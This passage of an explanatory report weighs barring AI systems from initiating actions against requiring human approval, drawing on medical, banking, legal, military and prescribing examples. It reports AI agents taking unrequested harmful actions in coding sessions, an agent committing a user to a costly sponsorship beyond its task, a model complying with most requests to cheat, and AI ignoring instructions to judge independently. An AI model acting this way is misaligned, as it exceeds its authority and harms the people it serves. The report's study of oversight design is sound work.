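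The AI's second opinion raised physicians' scores on these practical decisions in 52 cases and lowered them in 12, about 8% of the total. The physicians also influenced the AI, which often failed to follow its instructions to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answer. In a sample of cases, the AI's list included all three of a physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them and 3% of the time when it had not. A bank that asks officers to write down their view first should therefore keep that view from the system until the system has produced its own answer.

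Other evidence also favours early advice. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites research in which suggestions significantly improved physicians' accuracy when given before the physicians had formed a hypothesis but helped very little afterwards. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a 2025 study of blood disorders, found that lists of possible diagnoses from a language model helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. Much of the benefit disappeared when the model's output was biased.

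The order in which people see AI output affects their judgment outside medicine too. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 Americans four products from Amazon. Participants rated each product after reading its description, again after reading either an AI summary of customer reviews or some of the reviews themselves, and again after reading the other. Whichever they read first anchored their opinion, and only the reviews could change an opinion they had already formed. AI summaries had more influence when they came first, while reviews had about the same influence in either position. Participants consistently called the reviews more helpful and often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them.

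The shoppers were choosing garbage bags and dog leashes for an imaginary friend, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about banking. But an officer could easily copy the order by reading the twelve transfers before the system's summary of them. This would also matter under a formal bar, because a summary can anchor a reader without recommending anything.

None of these experiments tests a formal bar. Physicians who answered first still received the machine's recommendation, which a formal bar would forbid. The unaided answers in Everett and colleagues' trial are closer to what a strict bar on all machine assistance would produce, and they were the worst in the study.

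### Advice from a person or a machine

In the second comparison, people judge the same advice attributed to different sources. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each participant diagnosed eight chest X-rays with written advice, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts had written all of it, but half the participants thought it came from an AI system and the rest from an experienced radiologist.

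Wrong advice greatly reduced diagnostic accuracy, and labelling the advice as machine-written made no significant difference. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians gave a wrong diagnosis both times the advice was wrong. The radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought a machine had written it, but they relied on it just as much.

In a 2023 follow-up, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians received only correct advice and were more accurate when it was labeled as coming from an AI. They may have been more willing to follow a machine, but the study cannot show whether they would also have followed incorrect advice from it.

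Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, found the opposite tendency. Their 505 participants rated the logic of 32 comments on news stories, half of which contained a fallacy such as a false dilemma. On a five-point scale, comments with fallacies averaged 3.35 when labelled as human-written, 2.53 when labelled as AI-written and 2.40 when unlabelled. People were about as sceptical of comments they thought an AI had written as of unlabelled ones, and less sceptical when they thought the writer was human. The labels made no such difference to comments with sound reasoning.

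People may distrust advice labeled as AI-generated and still be influenced by it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports the finding in its title from an experiment with messages about public policy. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), participants rated the overall quality of AI-written advice higher when it had a non-AI label than when it had no label. But the study measured opinions of the advice, and the radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' experiment showed that people's opinion of advice does not always match how much they rely on it.

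The closest comparison of machine and human proposers used real first opinions from both. Many breast screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) gave four radiologists the mammograms of 220 women, on which either a commercial AI system or one of five other radiologists had already marked suspicious areas. These second readers could confirm, dismiss or add marks. In a random half of cases, they knew whether the first reader was a person or a machine.

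The final decisions were right 80.8% of the time after an AI first reading and 85.0% after a human one. At the cancer rate found in ordinary screening, the AI-first process would call back about 208 women in every 1,000 for further tests, compared with 168 when a human read first, mainly because of the AI's false alarms. Once Sossavi and colleagues adjusted for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after an AI reading (odds ratio 2.14, 95% interval 1.45 to 3.15). The second readers were better at correcting the AI's errors than those of human first readers.

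This doesn't necessarily mean they checked the machine more carefully, because some of its mistakes were easy to spot. Readers dismissed 63% of its false alarms about large benign calcium deposits, but only 21% of those about benign masses. One of the researchers also works for the company that makes the AI. Still, readers made better decisions when they were told who had made the first reading (odds ratio 1.58), which suggests that a clear label is useful whoever makes the proposal.

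Together, these studies give little reason to think that people check a machine's proposals less carefully than a colleague's. They support a more general worry about how people review anyone's proposals. But they used equal numbers of proposals from machines and colleagues, and a machine that makes hundreds a day could wear out a reviewer in a way no colleague would.

### Approval rates in agent products

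Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

That figure alone doesn't show how well users review, as with the two banks that each closed 97 of 100 flagged accounts. If 30 of 1,000 requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 97% of all requests. A reviewer who refuses 30 requests at random also approves 97%, but on average stops only about one harmful request. To tell these reviewers apart, someone has to know which requests should have been refused.

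Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier, a separate program that checks each command, blocked 89% of the same commands.

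This is much stronger evidence of poor review than the 97%, but the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic was also making the case for a product change, and in August 2026 it made automatic checking the default for many users. It supported the change with data from real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic checking. Users were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so their work may have differed in other ways.

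Users reject Claude's plans for whole tasks 39% of the time, compared with 3% for single actions. This difference is relevant to an initiation bar because the same product initiates both. Users probably think more about plans because they see them less often and can tell what they are for. The difference could also be because plans are wrong more often, or because users reject them to request changes. Still, it suggests that a bank could get better review by sending officers a few complete cases instead of many small requests.

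Experience changes how people supervise an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, users went from interrupting the agent in 5% of its turns to about 9%. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops or the user interrupts.)

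Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, since someone who approves every action has less need to interrupt. The figures don't show whether the interruptions came at the right moments, and people who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting or more skilled from the start. Watching also works only if there is time to step in. A programmer can often undo a file change, but by the time an officer notices a mistaken closure the next morning, a customer's rent payment may already have failed.

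### Testing the remedies

A bank whose review is weak can try to strengthen it before prohibiting machine proposals. The remedy closest to an initiation bar is to have people give their own answer before they see the machine's, because this makes them form a view of their own. Evidence from non-experts is mixed. Fogliato and colleagues cite one study in which answering first reduced reliance on wrong advice, one in which it slightly improved predictions, and one of their own in which it made no detectable difference. Together with the trials of radiologists and physicians, these results support requiring people to answer first where wrong advice is especially harmful, more than they support requiring it everywhere.

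Explanations do not reliably help people review a machine's recommendations. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and pictures showing the basis for the recommendations did not remove the harm. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can make people rely on a system too much, but they can reduce this overreliance when checking the answer is easy compared with working it out alone. In the money mule case, a fluent paragraph about suspicious behaviour could therefore be worse than a list of the twelve transfers that the officer can open and check.

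Delay can help too. Researchers have tested software that makes people wait for the machine's answer or shows it only on request. Fogliato and colleagues report that such methods improved performance and reduced reliance on AI, but made decisions slower. Rosbach and colleagues found that people relied on the AI more when they were short of time, so a bank that introduces a delay but keeps the same quotas may undo the benefit.

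Making disagreement easy also helps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's suggestions. They corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction took extra effort. An approval screen with one button for "close the account" and a long form for anything else would discourage disagreement in the same way. In the experiments on saying "I don't know", people were more willing to override AI when money was at stake, but they still withheld judgement less often than people without AI advice.

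A warning about the particular case can work better than a general warning that AI makes mistakes. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so the separate effect of the traffic light is unknown.

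Planted errors have mostly been used to measure review. A bank could also use them to improve it, by regularly sending officers a few false proposals and telling them afterwards which ones they missed. The decline in refusals over Anthropic's long sessions is a reason to try this, since people stop looking after a run of good proposals and an occasional bad one would interrupt that run. No one has yet shown that officers would stay alert between tests. The bank would also need to ensure that approving a test could never close a real account, just as Anthropic made sure that its dangerous commands could do no harm.

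The last common remedy is a second reviewer. In Sossavi and colleagues' study, human and AI first readers together produced 394 false alarms and missed 52 cancers. The second readers corrected 193 of the false alarms but found only 20 of the missed cancers. They also introduced 68 new errors, dismissing 13 correctly marked cancers and raising 55 false alarms. Overall, they reduced the number of errors by 145, but they were better at rejecting bad proposals than at noticing missing ones. An officer who checks closures may similarly stop many wrong ones without discovering the mules that the system failed to flag.

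The second reviewer can also be a machine. In Anthropic's test, the classifier alone caught 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89.0%. Requiring the human testers' approval as well would have stopped only six more, raising the share to 89.6%. Human approval therefore added almost nothing for obvious dangers of this kind. The result may not carry over to account closures, where the right decision can depend on a customer's circumstances, such as whether their relatives have just survived an earthquake.

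### A direct test of an initiation bar

No published experiment appears to directly compare barring AI systems from initiating an action with requiring a person to approve it. *Agency Over Time* (Sarraf and Iden, 2026) describes a related experiment that is still planned. For four weeks, people will use an AI writing assistant for a business consulting task, and either the user or the system will start each interaction. The experiment will measure whether people feel in control and how much they value the AI's output, but it is not designed to test who makes better decisions. Sarraf and Iden have not yet reported results.

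A direct test would need officers to judge the same accounts under different rules. A researcher could assign them at random to five groups:

| What the officer receives | What it represents |
|---|---|
| The customer's ordinary records, with no input from the system | A strict bar in its most cautious form |
| Facts selected by the system, with no recommendation | A formal bar |
| The same facts and a recommendation | An approval rule |
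| The same facts, then the recommendation after the officer has written down a view | An approval rule with the human answering first |
| The same facts and recommendation, labelled as a human analyst's | A human proposer |

Comparing the second group with the third would isolate the effect of the recommendation. If the fourth group did as well as the second, a bank could get the benefit of the bar and still keep the system's proposals. Comparing the third group with the fifth would show whether it matters that a machine made the proposal.

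The cases should include money mules, honest customers whose transfers look suspicious, and customers for whom a payment cap would be better than closing the account. The researcher should count both the mules that officers miss and the accounts they wrongly close, because if only wrongful closures counted, a group that never closed an account would look best. The researcher should also record whether officers thought of a cap.

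Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose officers wrongly close 40% of the planted innocent accounts under an approval rule and 30% under a formal bar. A researcher would need about 350 planted accounts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. If one case in 20 is planted, so that officers don't come to expect them, each group would need about 7,000 cases. The real number would be higher, because decisions by the same officer tend to be similar.

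The experiment would also have to last for months, because an hour with six cases cannot reproduce the fatigue of a long queue or the gradual loss of skill that supporters of a bar fear. At the end, every group should review a set of accounts with the system switched off. If officers who had only approved proposals then found fewer mules than officers who had opened their own cases, the bar would have a benefit that a better approval screen could not easily match.

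## Whether approving an action makes a person responsible for it

Experiments can show how often officers approve closures they should have refused, but not who should be held responsible for those closures. On one view, an officer who only approves a closure has signed off on someone else's act. On the other, anyone who accepts an action they were free to refuse makes it their own.

Being responsible for a harm can mean having to pay for it or deserving blame for it, and these often fall on different people. The customer can sue the bank in any case, so the dispute about approval matters most for the officer, who may be blamed, and for the software vendor, which may avoid blame.

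### Accepting what someone else has done

Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, offers some support for the view that approving an action makes a person responsible for it. If an agent does something that the principal (the person or company they act for) never authorised, the principal can ratify the act by accepting it afterwards. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, the act then has the same effect as if the principal had authorised it from the start, so the principal is bound even if the idea was entirely the agent's.

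Ratification binds only a principal who knows the material facts or knowingly goes ahead without them. In *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc* (2018), the appeals judge Ikuta takes an example from the Restatement. An agent buys a chandelier, and the principal accepts the purchase without inspecting it, knowing that it came from an old building. The principal has taken the risk that the chandelier needs expensive rewiring.

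The case concerned an illegal text message advertising loans. The court did not hold the marketing company that had hired the sender responsible, because the company didn't know that the sender was breaking the law and had seen nothing that would have made a reasonable person investigate. In 2019, the same court allowed a claim against a student loan company whose debt collectors had made unlawful calls. A jury could find that the company had ratified the calls by staying silent and keeping the benefits despite warning signs, according to JD Supra.

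By these standards, an officer who reads the twelve transfers and approves the closure has fully accepted it. So has an officer who approves it without opening the file, because they know they haven't read it. An officer has an excuse only if the file looked complete but wasn't, for example if the system left out a letter in which the customer explained the transfers.

Strictly speaking, the officer's approval is ordinary authorisation rather than ratification, because it comes before the closure. In *Ratification*, DeMott, who was in charge of drafting the Restatement as its Reporter, explains that a principal can authorise an agent in advance in very general terms, whereas ratification requires informed consent to specific conduct. Approving a machine's proposal falls somewhere between the two, because nothing has happened yet but the officer receives a finished plan that the officer did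 not make. The stricter standard of informed consent therefore seems a fairer test of whether the officer has really adopted the plan.

Ratification also normally ends the principal's claims against the agent, according to DeMott, though American law makes an exception for a principal who ratifies the act only to avoid a loss. For example, if an agent lends the principal's money without permission and the borrower goes bankrupt, the principal can file a claim in the bankruptcy and still sue the agent. If courts treated AI proposals the same way, a bank that approved a bad one might weaken its claim against the vendor.

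Applying these rules to AI requires an analogy, because the definition of agency in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) covers only a person who consents to act for another. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) likewise points out that software does not agree to be under anyone's control. Under the Restatement, an agent who wants the principal's consent to a conflict of interest must disclose every material fact. An AI agent can't owe this duty, so, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues, the law would have to place it on someone else, such as the company that deploys the agent.

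### Contracts that nobody reviewed

The analogy is unnecessary in contract law, because American states have passed laws that cover software. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model law that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. It defines an electronic agent as a program used independently "to initiate an action" or to respond to messages, without review by an individual.

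Section 14 of the Act, as worded in the West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction*, allows two such programs to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or agreed. If a shop's stock program orders 400 boxes of paper from a supplier's sales program overnight, the shop can't escape the contract merely because no one there knew about the order. The drafters' comments explain that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine.

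Under Section 10, a single click can determine whether a customer may cancel a mistaken order. If a customer types 100 instead of 10 when ordering from a shop's program, and the program gave no chance to correct the mistake, the customer can cancel by promptly notifying the shop and returning the goods unused. A customer who clicked through a confirmation screen does not have that right.

The Act confirms that people can be bound by actions they did not originate. But the shop is bound by the order even without approving it, so its responsibility comes from putting the program to work rather than from approval. California's AB 316 rests on a similar idea, as Yao (2026) notes in *Acting with AI*. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot rely on the system's autonomy as a defence in itself.

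Yao discusses a case in which a person gave an AI agent a task but did not approve the result. In March 2026, the New York Times reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked the agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman told the organisers he couldn't pay for the sponsorship, and eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

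Heyneman initiated the task, but the agent initiated the sponsorship, and he rejected it when he found out. Yao proposes judging liability by whether the user controlled or knowingly approved the means the agent chose. A general request for access to Davos would not be enough, although a user who had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to make contracts might share the fault. Under this approach, approving a specific commitment creates more responsibility than making a general request.

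### Credit for a finished work

The other side has better legal support in areas where the law gives people credit. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register the copyright in a picture, listing his "Creativity Machine" as the only author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, appeals judge Millett (2025) upheld the refusal to register it because a copyrighted work must be "authored in the first instance by a human being". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026 (Schneider, 2026, *The Final Word?*).

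The US Copyright Office concluded in its January 2025 report on copyright and AI that approving a machine's finished picture does not make someone its author. In the Office's view, even a user who revises a prompt many times before choosing a picture has accepted the system's interpretation of the prompt rather than created what the picture expresses. Users can still have rights in their own contributions, such as a drawing that remains visible in the output or a creative arrangement of several outputs.

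By the same reasoning, the user who initiated the picture by asking for it isn't its author, because copyright depends on control over the expression. An officer who opens a closure case after the system has selected and arranged all the facts may have little more control over the outcome than that user.

Patent law similarly requires an inventor to conceive the invention, which means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention in their own mind. Someone who only recognises the value of another person's finished invention has not conceived it. In 2024, the US Patent and Trademark Office applied this to AI, explaining in guidance that giving an AI system a problem was not enough to make someone an inventor, and that recognising a good answer was not necessarily enough either. The Office withdrew that guidance in November 2025 and now compares AI systems to laboratory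 equipment, but it still requires a human to have conceived the invention.

Most of the reasons for these rules are not relevant to whether an officer should be responsible for a consequential action such as closing an account. Millett relied on the wording of the Copyright Act, under which authors own property, die, leave heirs and sign documents. She also pointed out that copyright exists to encourage creative work and that machines do not respond to economic incentives.

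Finding that nobody is responsible also has different consequences for authorship and liability. Anyone may copy a picture that has no human author, but if nobody is responsible for a wrongful closure, the customer is left with the loss. The law therefore has reason to demand more of a person before giving them credit than before holding them liable. For example, a publisher that accepts a finished manuscript does not become its author, but it may have to pay damages for a libel in it.

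Thaler's case also suggests that people could easily satisfy a rule requiring human origin. Thaler had told the Copyright Office that the machine created the picture autonomously, and the court did not consider his later argument that making and using the machine made him the author. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* predicts that the human-author requirement will have little practical effect, since it still lets people protect work they make with AI.

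### Blame without control

The view that approval is a mere signature is more persuasive as an argument about fairness to the approver. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb blame, protecting the technology and the organisations behind it.

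One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve was shut. Another example is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. They had to fly by hand in an emergency, and because of automation they had little practice at doing so at cruising altitude.

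An approver can be in a similar position. An officer who receives 200 proposed closures in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. If one is wrong, the record shows that the officer approved it but may not show how long the queue was. The bank set that workload, and the vendor designed the screen the officer used.

Yao would divide liability according to what the approver could see. Professionals who follow an expert's advice have a duty to question it, and may share the fault if they accept an obviously bad recommendation. If an AI system presented a doubtful recommendation as certain and hid its sources, Yao would shift liability towards the developer. If the system flagged the uncertainty and the professional ignored it, the professional would bear more of the liability.

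The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case that Yao uses as an example, had plenty of control. They filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and kept defending it after others questioned whether the decisions existed. They hadn't made up the citations themselves, but they could have looked them up, so the court had good reason to sanction them.

The moral crumple zone is a reason to give approvers more control or less blame, but it gives little support to barring AI systems from initiating actions. Under a formal bar, the officer could have the same queue and the same facts, selected by the same system, but would now be recorded as initiating the closure as well as approving it. If the closure turned out to be wrong, the bank could blame the officer for both.

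### Starting something in vague terms

Supporters of a bar could reply that people take more ownership of what they start themselves. Experiments in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) suggest that this depends on how they start it. Participants watched ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by exaggerating. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others used one of three methods to instruct a machine to report them.

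| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number on the die | about 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of examples to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Participants, not machines, initiated the cheating every time. To cheat by writing rules, they had to state, for example, that the machine should report a 2 as a 6. With the dial, they could ask for profit without stating the lie. In a second study, participants could choose whether to delegate, and those who did behaved in much the same way.

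The 15% figure partly reflects how the researchers defined honesty. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people choosing at random would have been honest about 14% of the time. But random choice would also have put only about 14% of them at the maximum-profit setting. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial cheated as much as possible, at least about twice the share expected by chance. The main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues measured how much people exaggerated.

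People usually instruct today's AI agents in ordinary language. When participants did this in the die-roll task, about 25% said they had asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between instructions to machines and to people. In a similar experiment on reporting income for tax, participants asked for slightly more cheating when instructing machines than when instructing people.

Human and AI agents differed much more in whether they obeyed. In the die-roll task, GPT-4 carried out 93% of requests for full cheating, while human agents carried out 42%, even though they earned more by complying. In the tax experiment, the rates were 61% and 26%. These are old models, and newer ones may refuse more often. But a human subordinate can object to a manager's vague or improper instruction, and replacing that person with an obedient machine removes this safeguard.

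Nobody in the experiments approved a machine's proposal to cheat, so they do not compare initiation with approval, and at most 60 cents was at stake in the die-roll task. They still suggest that being specific about an action matters more than initiating it. An officer who approves closing a named customer's account for a stated reason has to face what the bank is about to do. A manager who tells an agent to bring fraud losses down this quarter has, in a sense, initiated more, but can avoid thinking about any particular customer.

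### What a record of initiation would add

If a record shows that the officer approved the closure with the material facts, enough time and the authority to refuse, the officer is responsible for it. Evidence that the system proposed the closure would not excuse the officer. A record of which person or system started the action, when and on what authority is more useful for establishing who else shares the responsibility.

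| Dispute after a wrongful closure | What a record of informed approval shows | What documented initiation adds |
|---|---|---|
| The customer claims that nobody considered the case | What the officer read, and for how long | Little |
| The officer claims that the file was misleading | What the screen displayed | Who or what selected the facts |
| The bank blames the vendor | That the bank accepted the proposal | Which version of the system made the proposal, and on whose instructions |
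| A manager denies having wanted such closures | Nothing about the manager | The goal or setting the manager gave the system |

The record can help with the manager's denial only if it preserves the original instruction. An entry that reads "initiated by a person" would be true of everyone who turned the dial to maximum profit. It would also be true of Heyneman's trip to Davos, but it would not show that he had never asked for a sponsorship.

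Yao suggests four questions that a court could answer from a detailed log. Did a person set an overall objective? Does a chain of steps connect that objective to the harmful step? Was that step within the permissions the person had given? Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as an irreversible one, without asking for confirmation? If the company that controlled the log failed to keep it properly, Yao would let the court draw conclusions against the company.

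A bank can keep such records under an approval rule. A bar on initiation might make the records less informative, because officers would have to list themselves as the initiator of every closure, even when the system had selected facts that pointed only to closure.

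## Nuclear weapons, medical prescribing and reports to the authorities

A bank can usually reopen an account it closed by mistake. The case for an initiation bar ought to be stronger where mistakes do more damage. Outside finance, governments or companies have restricted AI systems in at least three kinds of action. US policy keeps people in the chain that leads to a nuclear launch. Utah's first agreement on AI prescribing let a system renew prescriptions but not start them. Anthropic tells its Claude models not to report wrongdoing to outsiders on their own initiative. Each rule reserves a different step for people, and only Utah's was a full initiation bar.

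### Who may recommend a nuclear launch

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. Before that order, sensors have to detect an attack and advisers have to present options. After it, officers check that the order is genuine and crews carry it out.

U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, now makes it US policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear weapons. A positive action is one a person takes to carry out the decision, so a system that launched unless an officer cancelled in time would break the principle, even though the officer had a veto.

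But execution comes after the president has decided, and Section 1638 has no rule about who may suggest the decision. It also contains favourable language about AI in early warning networks and in planning. Encode is a campaign group that helped develop the provision. Its *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* describes the provision as keeping "final authorization" under human control, wording that fits an approval rule.

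The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop for actions critical to informing the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons, as well as to executing them. An AI system that sent a launch recommendation straight to the president would probably breach that commitment, but it probably wouldn't if an officer read the recommendation first and passed it on.

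| Step | 2022 Review | Section 1638 |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting an attack | A person in the loop, if the step is critical to informing the president | AI may help |
| Recommending a launch | The same | No rule |
| Ordering a launch | The president | The president |
| Checking that the order is genuine | A person in the loop | AI must not compromise the check |
| Carrying out the order | A person in the loop | Positive human actions |

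Presidents Biden and Xi used broader language when they met in Lima in November 2024, affirming the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) connected this position with Section 1638. Neither the statement nor any rules published by either government require humans to select the options as well as choose among them, though one could argue that a president who chooses among options a machine selected doesn't fully control the decision. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control, with the United States and Russia voting against it.

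So an AI system could probably recommend a launch that the president then ordered, at least if a person stood between them. Whether the president would really be in control depends on the time available. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Failures of Biden's Nuclear Posture Review* criticizes a US force posture that could give a president ten minutes to decide. In Aghion and Tirole's model, such urgency shifts real authority to whoever makes the recommendation.

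Romer and Rosenthal's point about bad fallbacks also applies, because a president may believe that waiting means losing US missiles on the ground. Their remedy is a better fallback, which has nothing to do with AI. The Union of Concerned Scientists gives the 2022 Review some credit for stating that US forces can withstand a first attack, because a president who believes this can wait to see whether the supposed incoming missiles land.

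A formal bar would help less than it seems, because people may treat a warning of incoming missiles as a reason to retaliate even if the system recommends nothing. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles, without recommending a response. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm false, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. Everyone was protected that night because an officer had a reason to doubt the machine, which a formal bar does not provide.

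The United States shows no sign of loosening the rule that reserves the final order to use nuclear weapons for humans, but AI could play a larger part in the steps before that order. In October 2024, General Anthony Cotton, who then led the US nuclear forces, argued for using AI to help commanders decide faster, while insisting that it must never make the decision. Faster analysis could give the president more time, but it could also mean that more of what the president hears in the ten minutes available to decide comes from AI.

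### Target lists from software

Machines already propose targets for conventional weapons. In April 2024, the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. The officers said that Lavender scored residents of Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that at one point it marked as many as 37,000 people. Officers then approved the names for bombing.

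One of the officers said he spent about 20 seconds on each name and described himself as a "stamp of approval". At that speed, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 working days. The officers also said that a sample check had found the system right about 90% of the time. If that held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

The content of the check was a bigger problem than its length. The officers said they mainly confirmed that the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks. This could catch a woman the system had marked by mistake but not a civilian man, who was the more likely error, so spending longer on the same check would have saved hardly anyone.

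The Israeli army disputed this account, denying that it used AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It called the system a database that helps analysts to cross-reference intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently and weigh the expected harm to civilians. The two sides therefore place the system in different rows of the table of arrangements. By the officers' account, software proposed targets and people approved them, whereas by the army's account, people proposed the targets using information from the software. Outsiders have no access to the logs that could settle the disagreement.

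Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg in February 2024 that AI had helped to find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month, and that a person checked the result of every step involving AI. The command had also tried software that recommended which weapon to use and in what order to attack, and found that it often did worse than people.

The volume of decisions puts pressure on reviewers. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that with the Maven targeting software, about 20 soldiers in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps could do work that took some 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. The corps was aiming for 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

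US policy on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not forbid software to nominate targets, so there was no bar on machine initiation to loosen. An air strike is as irreversible as a nuclear strike for the people it hits, but an army that makes 1,000 such decisions an hour gives each one far less attention than a president would give a nuclear launch.

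### Utah's bar on new prescriptions

In the United States, normally only a licensed person may write a prescription. In October 2025 Utah agreed to waive part of that requirement for Doctronic, a company whose AI system talks to patients about their health. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties have signed despite its title, allows the system to authorise a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days for a drug that a licensed professional has already prescribed. The system may not start a prescription or change a treatment plan.

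A prescription renewal begins when a patient asks for one. The system verifies who the patient is, checks the old prescription, and asks about side effects and changes in health. If it finds no problem, it recommends the renewal. In the first phase, a physician must approve the renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second phase, a physician reviews it soon afterwards, and in the third, physicians check a random sample.

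The ban on new prescriptions applied in all three phases, which makes it an initiation bar. Even in the first phase, when a physician was ready to read every recommendation, the system could not recommend a new drug. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) lists "initiating new prescriptions" among the things the system is strictly prohibited from doing.

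Utah's restriction was narrow, however, because the agreement covers only the renewal service. In ordinary practice, software can suggest a drug to a doctor. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, exempts systems that only advise a clinician who keeps the decision. Utah most likely imposed the restriction because it planned to take physicians out of individual decisions by the third phase and wanted the system to be working on familiar cases when that happened. If so, the restriction was meant to guard against later autonomy more than against a machine's proposals.

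Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) thought that even renewals went too far. In April 2026, they wrote that they had learned of the agreement only once the system was live, and asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that a refill is a clinical decision, and that unless someone considers the dose, side effects and new drug interactions each time, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state replied the next day that it would not suspend the pilot, because a physician was still reviewing every refill.

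That reply answered the board's objection only for the first phase. The board argued that each refill needs a clinician's judgement, and the plan was to stop requiring one later.

### What the reviewers found

The state has since released some figures, reported in Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). Doctronic's system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the remaining cases the system requested more information, such as a laboratory test. Physicians thought this caution was justified in 69% of those cases and excessive in 31%.

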